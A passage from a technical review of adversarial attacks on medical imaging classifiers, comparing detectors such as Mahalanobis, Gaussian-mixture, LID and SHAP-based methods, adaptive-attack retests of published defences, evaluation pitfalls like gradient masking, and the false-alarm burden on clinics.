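$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[d(y)^2 + \log|\Sigma| + 1024\,\log 2\pi\right]$$

Only the first term in the brackets depends on the image, so a limit on this probability is the same as a limit on the Mahalanobis distance. Li and Zhu set the limit so that 95% of the clean training images passed.

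The test is sensitive because it uses many activations. If the activations are independent and follow bell curves, *d*² averages 1,024 for clean images, and 95% of them fall below about 1,098. An attack that shifts every activation by half a standard deviation raises the average to 1,280, so a detector with its threshold at 1,098 flags practically every attacked image. With a single activation, the same shift would raise the share of images flagged from 5% to only 8%.

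Li and Zhu tested MGM on a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays. They attacked 1,000 test images with FGSM, PGD and two other iterative methods, and mixed the attacked images with the 1,000 originals. Against white-box attacks with a budget of 0.02, MGM scored 0.936 on FGSM and 0.975 on each of the other three. Li and Zhu call these F1 scores, but a system with no detector scores 0.5, which matches plain accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. If the scores are accuracies, a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags 5% of clean images would score 0.975.

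Transfer attacks computed on a ResNet-50 were harder to detect, even at a budget of 0.05. The score against PGD fell to 0.903, meaning MGM caught about 86% of the attacked images if it still flagged 5% of clean ones. Li and Zhu's explanation is that PGD maximises the disturbance inside the substitute, and less of it carries over to the target. The transferred attacks also harmed the classifier less. Without a detector, its AUC on the mixed images was 0.741 under transferred PGD and 0.616 under white-box PGD.

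#### One cluster for each diagnosis

An average over all patients may not resemble any of them. If healthy scans cluster in one place and diseased ones in another, the average lies between the two, where an attacked image may lie as well. Li, Pan and Zhu (2020), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, therefore fitted a separate model to each diagnosis. Their Gaussian mixture model, GMM, describes the clean images of class *i* as a blend of several bell curves:

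$$p(z\mid i) = \sum_j \pi_{ij}\,\mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_{ij},\Sigma_{ij})$$

where *z* is the list of activations in the second-to-last layer, and π is the share of the class that each curve covers. An image that the classifier labels "normal" then has to resemble other normal images.

They tested this on OCT scans of the retina with four possible diagnoses, using PGD attacks with a budget of 0.005. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. It averaged 0.85 on an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and 0.97 on one adversarially trained on both labelled and unlabelled scans. The 0.97 figure covers only the 136 attacks out of 1,000 that still fooled the adversarially trained network.

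The detector looks less effective on a second measure in the same study, which adds up misread clean scans, rejected clean scans and attacks that got through, then divides by the number of test scans. For the ordinarily trained network, the detector lowered this figure only from 0.965 to 0.892. It helped more on the adversarially trained network when the attack was twice as strong, lowering the figure from 0.912 to 0.450.

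None of these attackers took the detector into account. Yao, He and Zhou (2021) warn in *Medical Aegis* that an attacker who does can easily bypass existing medical defences.

### Counting dimensions

Local intrinsic dimensionality, LID, uses distances to neighbouring images instead of the distance to an average. On a line, doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours, and on a flat surface it quadruples them. The rate of growth therefore reveals how many directions the neighbours spread out in. The estimate from the *n* nearest neighbours is

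$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_n}\right)^{-1}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the distance from the image's activations to those of its *i*-th nearest neighbour.

Suppose the three nearest neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2 and 4. Dividing each distance by the largest and taking logarithms gives −1.39, −0.69 and 0. Their average is −0.69, and the LID is the negative reciprocal of that, about 1.4. For distances of 3.2, 3.6 and 4, the average is −0.11 and the LID is about 9.1. The first image has one close neighbour, as expected of an ordinary scan among similar ones. The second is about equally far from all three neighbours, which suggests that it has been pushed away from the region where real scans lie. The detector calculates an LID at every layer, and a simple classifier trained on clean and attacked images combines them.

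Kernel density is a cruder test of the same idea. It asks how crowded the neighbourhood is:

$$\mathrm{KD}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x'\in X_k}\exp\left(-\frac{\|z(x)-z(x')\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

*X*ₖ is the set of training images with the diagnosis the classifier gave, and σ sets how quickly a neighbour's contribution fades with distance. A low value means few images with that diagnosis look similar to the input inside the network.

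### Easy to attack and easy to detect

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) reports the most optimistic results for these detectors. Ma, Niu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, starting from ImageNet weights, for each of three binary diagnosis tasks, which used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. A white-box PGD attack with a maximum perturbation of 1/255 cut accuracy from 91.0% to 0% on retinal photographs, from 94.0% to 0% on X-rays, and from 87.6% to 0.4% on skin images.

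Ma and colleagues say medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, which often require a perturbation larger than 8/255. But their figure for photographs is for targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer out of many. When there are only two diagnoses, an attack just has to produce the other one, so part of the difference comes from the task.

They give two reasons for the weakness. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture, so the network responds to large areas unrelated to the disease. The second is that a ResNet-50 is too complex for such simple tasks, which makes its loss rise very steeply around each image. They support the second reason with plots of the loss but did not train smaller networks to test it. Rodriguez's group did, and found no steady trend with depth among ResNets.

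The same simplicity could make the attacks easy to spot. Ma and colleagues found that medical images activate only a small part of the network's internal maps, while everyday photographs activate a large part, so a small disturbance stands out more on a medical image. They also mapped the regions that most influenced each answer. The attack shifted the most influential region from the ear to the face in a photograph of a cat, and from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis in the medical images.

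They then trained four kinds of detector on clean and attacked images. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC over four attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner).

| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Activations, random forest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Activations, rounded | 0.99–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.87–0.95 |
| LID | 0.94–1.00 | 0.78–0.97 | 0.65–0.96 |

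On everyday photographs, by contrast, such detectors often scored below 0.80 against some of these attacks. LID did worst against FGSM on all three kinds of image.

In a further test, detectors trained only on FGSM or only on PGD reached an AUC of 1.00 against every other attack. The researchers trained and tested them on the same underlying images, changing only the attack, so the detectors had already seen every clean image in the test. The result therefore does not prove that a detector can recognise attacks it has never met. A fairer test would have used new patients as well as new attacks.

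### Smaller changes are harder to find

*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) tested five detectors on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI, using the same three collections as the group's 2021 study of adversarial training. Two of the detectors were complete networks, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, trained to sort attacked images from clean ones. The other three were simpler classifiers that used activations from a DenseNet-121. None of the five read the activations of the cancer classifier itself, a VGG16, so they monitor the image rather than the classifier's behaviour and would also work with a product whose internal activations are hidden.

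All five learned from images attacked with BIM. The table shows their accuracy on a mix of clean images and images attacked with PGD, at budgets of 0.004 (about one grey level) and 0.008.

| Detector | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 90.0%, 92.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7%, 99.8% | 99.9%, 100% | 80.5%, 93.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.1%, 96.9% | 75.6%, 84.2% | 93.9%, 95.3% |
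| Support vector machine | 92.6%, 96.2% | 74.4%, 82.0% | 83.9%, 84.1% |
| Random forest | 90.6%, 95.8% | 67.1%, 78.9% | 86.9%, 97.9% |

Where detection had room to improve, the larger perturbation was easier to detect, and detection got worse below 0.004. Training on smaller perturbations helped until the differences became too slight for the detector to learn. Weaker attacks also do less damage, which Joel and colleagues find reassuring, but in their 2021 study PGD at 0.002 already cut the accuracy of undefended networks to about a quarter.

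They also compared detection with adversarial training, using an equal mix of clean and BIM-attacked images. Rejecting flagged images raised the classifier's accuracy from about 50% to 75.6% on CT, 76.4% on mammograms and 74.1% on MRI. Adversarial training gave 75.8%, 66.6% and 87.9%. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because the adversarially trained network had to diagnose everyone, while the detection figures exclude the attacked images that the detector caught. With detection, 75.6% means that the remaining patients get roughly the normal accuracy and the attacked ones get no diagnosis.

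### The behaviour graph

MGM and LID treat a layer's activations as a plain list. *Topological safeguard for evasion attack interpreting the neural networks' behavior* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues, 2024) also uses the connections between neurons. It represents the network as a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose edges are connections, each weighted by the activation that travels along it. Each image produces its own graph, called the behaviour graph.

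The graph covers only the dense layers at the end of the network, which turn the image's features into a diagnosis. In an earlier version, Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues counted 770 neurons there out of 4,694, and left out the rest partly to save work. The detector receives four kinds of information about each neuron:

- Impact compares the neuron's output with what it received from the layer before.
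- Influence is 1 for the most active neurons in a layer, counted from the top for as long as their combined activation stays within half of the layer's total, and 0 for the others.
- Input proportion is the share of the neuron's inputs that are not zero.
- Specialisation is how often the neuron is among the ten most active in its layer for images of a given class, so there is one value for cancer and one for no cancer.

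Suppose a layer has five neurons with activations of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The first supplies 40% of the total, and adding the second would bring the share to 70%, so only the first has an influence of 1. Every neuron in the next layer has an input proportion of 0.8, because four of the five inputs are active.

A graph convolutional network then processes the resulting graph. At each step, it updates each neuron's description by combining it with the descriptions of connected neurons. After several steps, it classifies the whole graph as clean or attacked.

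The researchers again used breast-tissue slides, with between 8,087 and 9,489 attacked images for each of three attacks and the same number of originals. They trained one detector for each attack and a fourth on all the attacks together, then ran three older detectors on the same slides. Among these, NSS looks for disturbed statistics in the image itself, and KD+BU combines kernel density with a measure of the network's uncertainty.

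| Attack | Behaviour graph | LID | NSS | KD+BU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.3% | 67.7% | 80.8% | 72.8% |
| BIM | 96.9% | 68.3% | 80.3% | 79.5% |
| PGD | 95.7% | 68.6% | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| All three | 92.2% | – | – | – |

These figures are accuracies on equal numbers of clean and attacked slides. If its errors are split evenly between the two groups, a detector with 92.2% accuracy would wrongly flag about eight in every hundred clean slides. The study doesn't give a separate false-positive rate or the perturbation budget, so its figures are hard to compare with those of Joel or Ma.

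It isn't clear that the graph helps. In dense layers, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so the wiring differs little from one image to another. A detector that received only the influence value, a single yes or no for each neuron, was 91.3% accurate, less than one point below the full version. But it still used the graph network, and Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues don't report a test of the same activations without any connections, which would settle the matter. They compare their method with an earlier detector of that type only in theory.

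LID and KD+BU performed poorly, although Ma's group had found kernel density nearly perfect. Texture fills the whole tissue slide, so by Ma's reasoning, attacks on slides might be as hard to detect as attacks on everyday photographs.

### Looking at the explanation

A detector can also examine which parts of the image led to the diagnosis. In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed use SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. Suppose a model gives a probability of disease of 0.3 with no information about a patient, 0.7 with only a shadow on the lung, 0.4 with only the heart size, and 0.9 with both. The shadow raises the probability by 0.4 if it is added before the heart size and by 0.5 if it is added after, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.45. The same calculation gives heart size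 a value of 0.15, and the two values add up to the whole rise from 0.3 to 0.9.

For an X-ray, the method gives such a value to every pixel. Calculating the values exactly would take far too long, so Watson and Al Moubayed approximated them using gradients. Their classifier, a DenseNet-121, detected an enlarged heart with 82% accuracy, which PGD reduced to 0%. The important pixels formed clusters in the chest on an original X-ray but were scattered on attacked versions.

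Some detectors were trained on SHAP values from both clean and attacked X-rays. Another, an autoencoder, was trained to rebuild SHAP values from clean X-rays only, on the assumption that it would rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. A small classifier then judged each image by the size of the rebuilding error. The table shows accuracy against the attack used in training and against a different attack. In each cell, the first figure is for detectors trained on PGD and the second is for detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner.

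| Detector | Same attack | Different attack |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network on SHAP values | 100%, 100% | 55%, 65% |
| Small dense network on SHAP values | 99%, 100% | 58%, 46% |
| Autoencoder (variational) | 88%, 85% | 86%, 88% |
| Kernel density | 83%, 84% | 72%, 66% |

The detectors with perfect scores had learned to recognise one attack and did little better than guessing on the other. This is the opposite of Ma's result, and it is better evidence about what would happen in practice, because a hospital would not know which attack to expect. The autoencoder was less accurate on familiar attacks, but changing the attack hardly affected its accuracy.

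Kernel density also did worse in Watson and Al Moubayed's tests than in Ma's, though both used chest X-rays. One likely reason is that Watson and Al Moubayed stopped PGD as soon as the diagnosis flipped, which disturbs the activations less than using the whole perturbation budget. A stability check, by contrast, works best against attacks that stop early.

Results were weaker on electronic health records, where the attack changes a few entries in a patient's history instead of thousands of pixels. The autoencoder was 66% accurate on one collection and 53% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. A network trained on the attack reached 77% and 81%.

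### Layers that disagree

Like MGM, newer detectors learn mainly from clean images, but they follow the image through several layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a perturbation grew from each layer to the next. Attacks produced unusual growth at some point in 87.5% of cases, usually with one dominant jump, while ordinary changes such as cropping, flipping or random noise did so in 3.6%.

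A detector in use has no clean original for comparison, so it can't measure this growth directly. Yun and colleagues instead train small networks to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last one:

$$e_k(x) = \|z_k(x) - R_k(z_L(x))\|^2$$

Here *z*ₖ is the activation pattern at layer *k*, *z*_L is the pattern at the last layer, and *R*ₖ is the reconstruction network. For clean images, the reconstruction errors are small and fairly even across layers. If an attack takes effect between two layers, the last layer's activations no longer match the earlier ones, so the error jumps at one or two layers. A second score measures how much the network's output changes when the image changes slightly.

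On everyday photographs from ImageNet, the combined detector had an AUC of 0.976 against FGSM, above 0.999 against PGD and 0.912 against Carlini-Wagner. In a comparison on smaller images, it added about 1.5 times as many weights as the classifier had, while a rival that depends on a large external network added 12 times as many. On its own, the detector did poorly against an attacker who knew about it.

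Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (*Pulling Back the Curtain*, 2025) attach small auxiliary networks to between 12 and 16 points in a classifier without changing its weights. Each network compresses the activations at its point and learns a centre for every class on the surface of a sphere. Training enforces a clear gap between classes, so clean images cluster tightly around their centres and a small disturbance causes a noticeable shift. They report better detection than earlier methods that use no attacked images, on photographs of mammals and other everyday subjects. They did not test medical images.

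### What the detectors need

Reading activations requires access to the classifier's internals. A hospital that buys a closed product receives only the diagnosis, so the manufacturer would have to build the detector in. The detector can need little extra computation. MGM adds about a million multiplications per image, while the network already needs billions. SHAP values and behaviour graphs need more computation, but neither study reports how much time they added to a diagnosis.

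The detectors also need many images known to be clean. The covariance matrix for 1,024 activations has 524,800 distinct entries, and Li and Zhu could estimate it because they had nearly 90,000 X-rays for training and validation. They list reducing that requirement as future work. Fitting a separate model for each diagnosis divides the data further, leaving very little for a disease with only thirty known cases.

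A new scanner can change a network's activations in the same way an attack does. If a scanner software update shifted them as much as the attack in the MGM example did, the detector would flag nearly every ordinary patient's image. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, whose detector tests stability under noise, list differences in brightness and channels between types of scan among the main obstacles to detecting attacks in medicine.

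Yun and colleagues saw the problem on everyday photographs, where thresholds set on one kind of image flagged too many clean images of another kind. They reset the threshold using fresh clean images. For a false-positive rate of 5%, a hospital would score 999 clean scans from the new machine, sort the scores and use the 950th as the threshold. In Yun and colleagues' tests, resetting the threshold brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. The hospital would have to repeat the process whenever the scanner, the patients, the image processing or the classifier changed, and be sure each time that nobody had tampered with the new scans.

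Even a well-calibrated detector reacts to unusual images, and sick patients' scans are often unusual. In Watson and Al Moubayed's tests, X-rays showing an enlarged heart made up 29% of the collection but 40% of the detector's mistakes, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as the others to be misjudged. Li and Zhu noticed that this sensitivity can also be useful. With MGM in place, the classifier's AUC on a mix of clean and attacked X-rays was 0.820, slightly above the 0.817 it got on clean X-rays alone. They suggest that the classifier would have had trouble with the clean images MGM rejected. A doctor should probably look at those patients, but the flag is very weak evidence that anyone altered their scans.

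## How do the defences fare, alone and combined, against an attacker who knows them?

Li and Zhu's detector, MGM, caught nearly all the white-box attacks in their own test, but those attacks were designed to fool only the classifier. When Levy and colleagues built attacks to fool both the classifier and the detector at once, the defended system's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 4%. They argued that the medical defences published by then were built on the assumption that an attacker would ignore the defence.

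### Why a fixed attack overstates protection

In the two-activation example, the attacked scan stood out because its activations were 6 and 0, not the 3 and 3 of real pneumonia. The attack was designed only to reach a score of 6, with no preference for how the activations produced it. An attacker who knows about the detector will aim for 3 and 3. This is harder, and sometimes impossible within the perturbation budget, but testing the detector against the first attack can't measure how often it is impossible.

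A defence can also defeat the test attack by accident, by leaving FGSM and PGD without a useful gradient. Multiplying every weight and the constant in the first section's linear classifier by 100 also multiplies every score by 100, so no diagnosis changes. The image that scored −2.51 now scores −251, and its probability of disease is about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero. When the correct label is "no disease", the slope for each pixel is this probability times the pixel's weight, so all 50,176 slopes are zero too.

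FGSM and PGD then cannot find a direction in which to change the pixels, so the classifier passes the test. But the same change of 0.01 per pixel would raise the score to +251 and flip the diagnosis.

Researchers call this gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting, found zero gradients in trained networks that were completely confident in their answers, and traced the zeros to the same kind of rounding.

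Two older studies made it widely known that defences often fail against attackers who know them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. Many failed even against an attacker who didn't know which detector was in use. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, misleading or random. Attacks adapted to this defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

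Two of the tested defences also appear in the medical literature. The LID method's accuracy fell to 5% on small everyday pictures, and that of the image transformations from Guo's group fell to 0% on ImageNet. Mądry's adversarial training kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, and nothing in the tests contradicted its designers' claims. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, a 2026 review, still finds that many published defences fail once attackers adapt to them.

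### What a sound test includes

Athalye and colleagues pointed out that one successful attack refutes a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack succeeds, which no experiment can do. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a checklist that Carlini and others published in 2019. Under this checklist, researchers should adapt the attack to the defence, try several different kinds of attack, and check that each has run until it stops improving. They should also state what the attacker knows and how much of the image may change. If the system includes a filter, a detector or a vote, the attack has to target the whole system.

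Many researchers now start with AutoAttack, the suite behind several of the accuracy figures for adversarial training. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it to run without tuning, because badly tuned attacks had flattered so many defences. It has four parts:

- Two versions of PGD shorten their steps when progress stalls. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss that stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by 100.
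- FAB looks for a nearby decision boundary.
- Square Attack doesn't use the gradient, so masking doesn't hinder it.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

Part of AutoAttack can't run unchanged on a classifier that chooses only between "disease" and "no disease". AutoAttack's scale-free loss divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, or in the targeted version by a gap that also involves the fourth, but such a classifier has only two scores. *Busting the Paper Ballot* used a modified loss. A medical study that reports AutoAttack results for a two-way diagnosis should therefore state which parts it ran.

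*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats two other criticisms of AutoAttack, that its changes to images can be easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. The first matters for a system with a detector, because AutoAttack targets only the classifier and isn't designed to evade detection. Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimum test.

Athalye's group listed several warning signs of a weak test, including a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, a single-step attack that beats a multi-step one, and a larger budget that does no more damage. The last of these appeared in both the tests of autoencoders by Ashraf's group and the tests of CLIPure by Fime's group.

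### Five medical defences retested

Levy's group rebuilt five defences published at well-known conferences and attacked each one within the budget that the defence's designers had used. Two of the defences, MGM and GMM, are detectors that look for unusual activations. The third is an ensemble that averages the answers of several networks trained partly on attacked images. The fourth, a denoiser, builds a noise-removing autoencoder into the classifier. The fifth, RBF, adds layers of radial basis functions, which respond according to how close their input is to a learned centre.

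| Defence and images | Clean images | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGM, chest X-ray | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Ensemble, lung CT | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Denoiser, chest X-ray | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| RBF, chest X-ray | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |
| GMM, chest X-ray | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| GMM, retinal scans | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

All figures are for the defended system. For GMM, "accuracy" is 100 minus the designers' error measure, which also counts clean scans that the detector rejects. On average, adapting the attack lowered the defences' accuracy by another 50 percentage points.

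Levy and colleagues say the defences failed because none of them stops the attacker from using the system's gradients. The gradients were easy to compute for MGM, the ensemble and the denoiser, and harder for RBF and GMM, which kept some accuracy. GMM's adversarial training may also have helped, though the ensemble uses it too and its accuracy fell to zero.

Levy calls the defences "useless", which is slightly unfair to GMM. Without GMM, the original attack reduced accuracy to 0% on both kinds of image, so 19.4% and 14.1% are improvements, though still too low for clinical use. On chest X-rays, RBF made the classifier easier to fool even before the attack was adapted. The original attack left 62.3% accuracy without RBF and 50% with it.

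The ensemble and RBF rows are less faithful to the original designs than the others, because the published networks did badly on Levy's clean images and the group replaced them with standard ResNets. For the denoiser row, the group computed the attacks on substitute models with the same defence, because the denoiser's designers had claimed protection only against attackers who lack the weights. Accuracy still fell to 3%, so an attacker who knows a defence's design may not need its weights to defeat it.

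### Can a defence survive an informed attacker?

In 2021, shortly before Levy's study appeared, Yao and colleagues had reported one that did, but Levy's group didn't test it. The system, Medical Aegis, builds on an experiment in which the researchers tried to shift a network's activations as far as possible with changes of at most 4/256. On retinal photographs, they raised the average activation in the second-to-last layer by 481%, but in an early layer by only 7%. So an attacker who disguises the late activations, which most detectors use, may still leave traces in the early ones.

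Medical Aegis first compresses the image as a JPEG, then applies a detector specific to the predicted diagnosis, which uses the classifier's early and late layers. The detector is adversarially trained against attacks aimed at the detector itself. Under several adaptive attacks, including one with full knowledge of the defence, the detector had an AUC between 0.987 and 1.00 on retinal photographs and chest X-rays.

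The designers ran these tests themselves, and another of their results suggests that the adaptive attacks could have been stronger. A Carlini-Wagner attack that took no account of the defence lowered the AUC on retinal photographs to 0.923. An attacker who knows about the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't. The comparison isn't exact, because Carlini-Wagner keeps the total change small, while the adaptive attacks could change every pixel by up to 16/256. But large changes are usually easier to detect, so an informed attacker would have reason to make smaller ones.

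Results for purification are more mixed. *Keep It Real* tested purifiers based on image compression on everyday photographs. One type had only masked the gradient and was vulnerable to attacks adapted to it. Another, which restores realistic detail, held up better and showed little sign of masking except under large perturbations.

A different reply to Levy is that few real attackers know so much. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in the 2023 workshop paper *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, call it unrealistic for an attacker to have a particular hospital's model and data. Levy answers that the classifier usually comes inside a commercial product, which an attacker can buy and take apart. Both can be right, since some hospitals train their own networks and others use a product that many hospitals share. Secrecy still gives only limited protection, because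 the attack on the denoiser needed only the design and similar training data, and designers of medical defences tend to publish both.

### Do combinations help?

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 5% of clean images. If their mistakes are independent, an attack gets past both only 1% of the time, and together they flag 9.75% of clean images. An informed attacker searches for images that both detectors miss, so the 1% figure no longer holds, but the pair still flags 9.75% of clean images.

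In Levy's table, the ensemble's accuracy fell to zero. It averaged several networks to make attacks harder, but networks trained for the same task share weaknesses, so they did not fail independently.

Medical Aegis gives better evidence for combining defences because it tests detectors with and without the compression step. The table shows results on retinal photographs attacked with a version of BIM that disguises its activations and also accounts for compression where it is used. "Caught" is the share of attacks flagged when the detector is allowed to reject 10% of clean images.

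| Detector | AUC, alone | AUC, with JPEG | Caught, alone | Caught, with JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.469 | 0.711 | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.007 | 0.751 | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| LID | 0.760 | 0.896 | 27.1% | 68.1% |
| Medical Aegis detector | 0.990 | 1.00 | 97.6% | 100% |

The Mahalanobis detector's AUC of 0.007 means it scored almost every attacked image as more normal than the clean ones. JPEG compression is a weak defence by itself, but it helped all four detectors, presumably because the attacker had less fine detail to work with and two goals to meet. Even so, a detector that catches 16% of attacks and rejects 10% of healthy images isn't much use. Most of the final result comes from training the detector against adaptive attacks.

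#### A hybrid for skin images

Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, compared single defences with a hybrid on photographs of skin lesions. Adversarial training cut the attacks' success rate by 58% but also cut accuracy on clean images by 12%. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, cut the success rate by 38% and did less well against PGD. The hybrid, which added JPEG compression, smoothing and denoising to adversarial training, blocked 72% of attacked images.

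These numbers are weak evidence about evasion because the experiment Gerhart and Iyangar describe used Nightshade, which poisons training images. They mention using FGSM and PGD to generate images for adversarial training, but describe no attack designed to get past the hybrid. They also write that the hybrid preserved 89% of the original clean accuracy, a drop of 3%, but these figures are consistent only if 89% is the accuracy itself. By Levy's account, distillation works by making the network so confident that an attacker can't compute good gradients, which is the weakness in the example with weights multiplied by 100.

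#### Robust-MAIL

*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) combines adversarial training with two sources of randomness. Its system, Robust-MAIL, replaces some learned filters with random ones and adds noise to the layers that weight parts of the image by importance. Against a fixed attack, the two sources worked better together than alone. On skin images under PGD, accuracy was 0% with neither, about 47% with random filters, 48% with noise and 61% with both. Extending the random filters to more of the network raised accuracy to nearly 66%.

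The attacks were PGD, BIM and a variant with momentum, all with access to the network and a budget of 4/255. The study also lists AutoAttack and Square Attack, but it generated those images on a substitute ResNet-101 and transferred them. That explains why Robust-MAIL appears to do better against AutoAttack (78.6% on skin images) than against PGD (65.6%). AutoAttack is usually the stronger test, so a reader could easily mistake the higher figure for the worst case.

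The white-box tests may also have been too easy. The network draws new random values each time it processes an image, but the study reports no attack that averages over them. The printed step size for PGD is 10/255, two and a half times the perturbation budget, so a single step can move a pixel from one limit to the other. Croce and Hein had already identified a badly chosen fixed step size as one reason PGD overestimates robustness.

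The TRADES network that Mouton's group trained on the same collection of tissue slides kept 57.45% accuracy under AutoAttack aimed at it, also at 4/255, while Robust-MAIL kept 45.7% under PGD. Mouton's images were smaller, which gives an attacker fewer pixels to change, and the two groups measured accuracy slightly differently. Even so, Robust-MAIL, the more elaborate defence, has not been shown to beat plain adversarial training.

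### What changes with chest X-rays

Ghamizi and colleagues argue that chest X-rays differ from the photographs in standard benchmarks, which usually show one thing and have labels that are rarely in doubt. They also argue that some diagnostic errors do far more harm than others. They reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers from 2018 to 2021. Each study used only one X-ray dataset, nine reduced the task to two classes, and only two considered a strong defence. Curl and colleagues noted in 2026 that researchers still judge attacks mainly by how often they succeed, which counts all errors equally.

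One patient can have several diseases at once, so Ghamizi's group compared the *k* findings that the classifier ranks highest with the *k* highest in the reference labels:

$$\mathrm{acc}_k = \frac{|\text{top } k \text{ true} \cap \text{top } k \text{ predicted}|}{k}$$

If the patient has fluid, infiltration and partial collapse, and the attacked classifier ranks infiltration, partial collapse and a nodule highest, the score for *k* = 3 is 2/3. An ordinary test might count this answer as a complete failure.

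The choice of *k* changed which model looked best. Under white-box PGD at 1/255, a network trained on one American collection scored 13.78% for *k* = 1 and 21.41% for *k* = 3, while one trained on three collections together scored 4.78% and 32.12%. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that robustness depends heavily on the training data and the measure. The effect of the training data is hard to confirm because their tables give no scores for unattacked images, and a network that often ranks the findings wrongly even without an attack will look fragile whatever the attack does. In one series, the score for *k* = 1 rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the attack budget increased, and they suspected that 25 steps of PGD had been too few.

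If two radiologists read the same clean X-ray differently, one may consider a changed prediction an error and the other a correction. One of the collections marks some findings as "uncertain" for this reason. Comparing several of the classifier's top-ranked findings with a consensus of doctors would reduce the problem. A test in which doctors judge whether an attack changed an image also needs to measure how often they disagree about unaltered images.

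Ghamizi's group proposed a score called RISK to account for some errors doing more harm than others. It weights each disease by how rarely it occurs with the original finding, multiplies each weight by the classifier's output for that disease after the attack, and adds the results. Infiltration and partial collapse often occur together, so confusing them adds less to the score than confusing infiltration with a collapsed lung. Attacks aimed at these unlikely diagnoses did more damage, reducing the first network's score for *k* = 1 to 2.69%. None of the usual measures tracked RISK.

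Rarity is a poor measure of harm, though. Two diseases that seldom occur together may need the same treatment, and RISK gives no extra weight to a cancer that needs urgent treatment. It also adds up only the findings that the classifier reports, so an attack that pushed every probability close to zero would have a RISK close to zero, even if it had hidden a tumour.

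## What would a defence demand of a clinic and of its regulators?

Attackers leave nearly all of a clinic's scans alone, so most of the alarms from any detector will be false. Take the noise test from Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, which on average found 94.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images. Suppose that an attacker has altered one scan in 10,000. (This rate is an assumption, because nobody knows the real one.) A million scans then include 100 attacked scans and 999,900 clean ones:

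$$100 \times 0.948 \approx 95 \text{ true alarms}, \qquad 999{,}900 \times 0.030 \approx 30{,}000 \text{ false alarms}$$

About one alarm in 317 is true. An alarm raises the probability that a scan has been attacked about 32-fold, but only from 0.01% to 0.32%. A hospital that sends 500 scans a day to the classifier would get 15 false alarms a day and a true one about every three weeks.

For half the alarms to be true, the detector could flag only about 95 of the 999,900 clean scans, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, which is roughly 300 times lower than 3.0%. The table repeats the calculation for other assumed attack rates.

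| Assumed attack rate | True alarms per million scans | False alarms per million scans | Share of alarms that are true | False-positive rate needed for half to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,480 | 29,700 | 24% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 948 | 29,970 | 3.1% | 0.095% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 29,997 | 0.32% | 0.0095% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 30,000 | 0.03% | 0.00095% |

At a false-positive rate of 3.0%, about one scan in 33 must have been attacked for half the alarms to be true. That rate of attack seems very unlikely in a hospital's own archive, but more plausible for an insurer that screens images sent in with suspicious claims.

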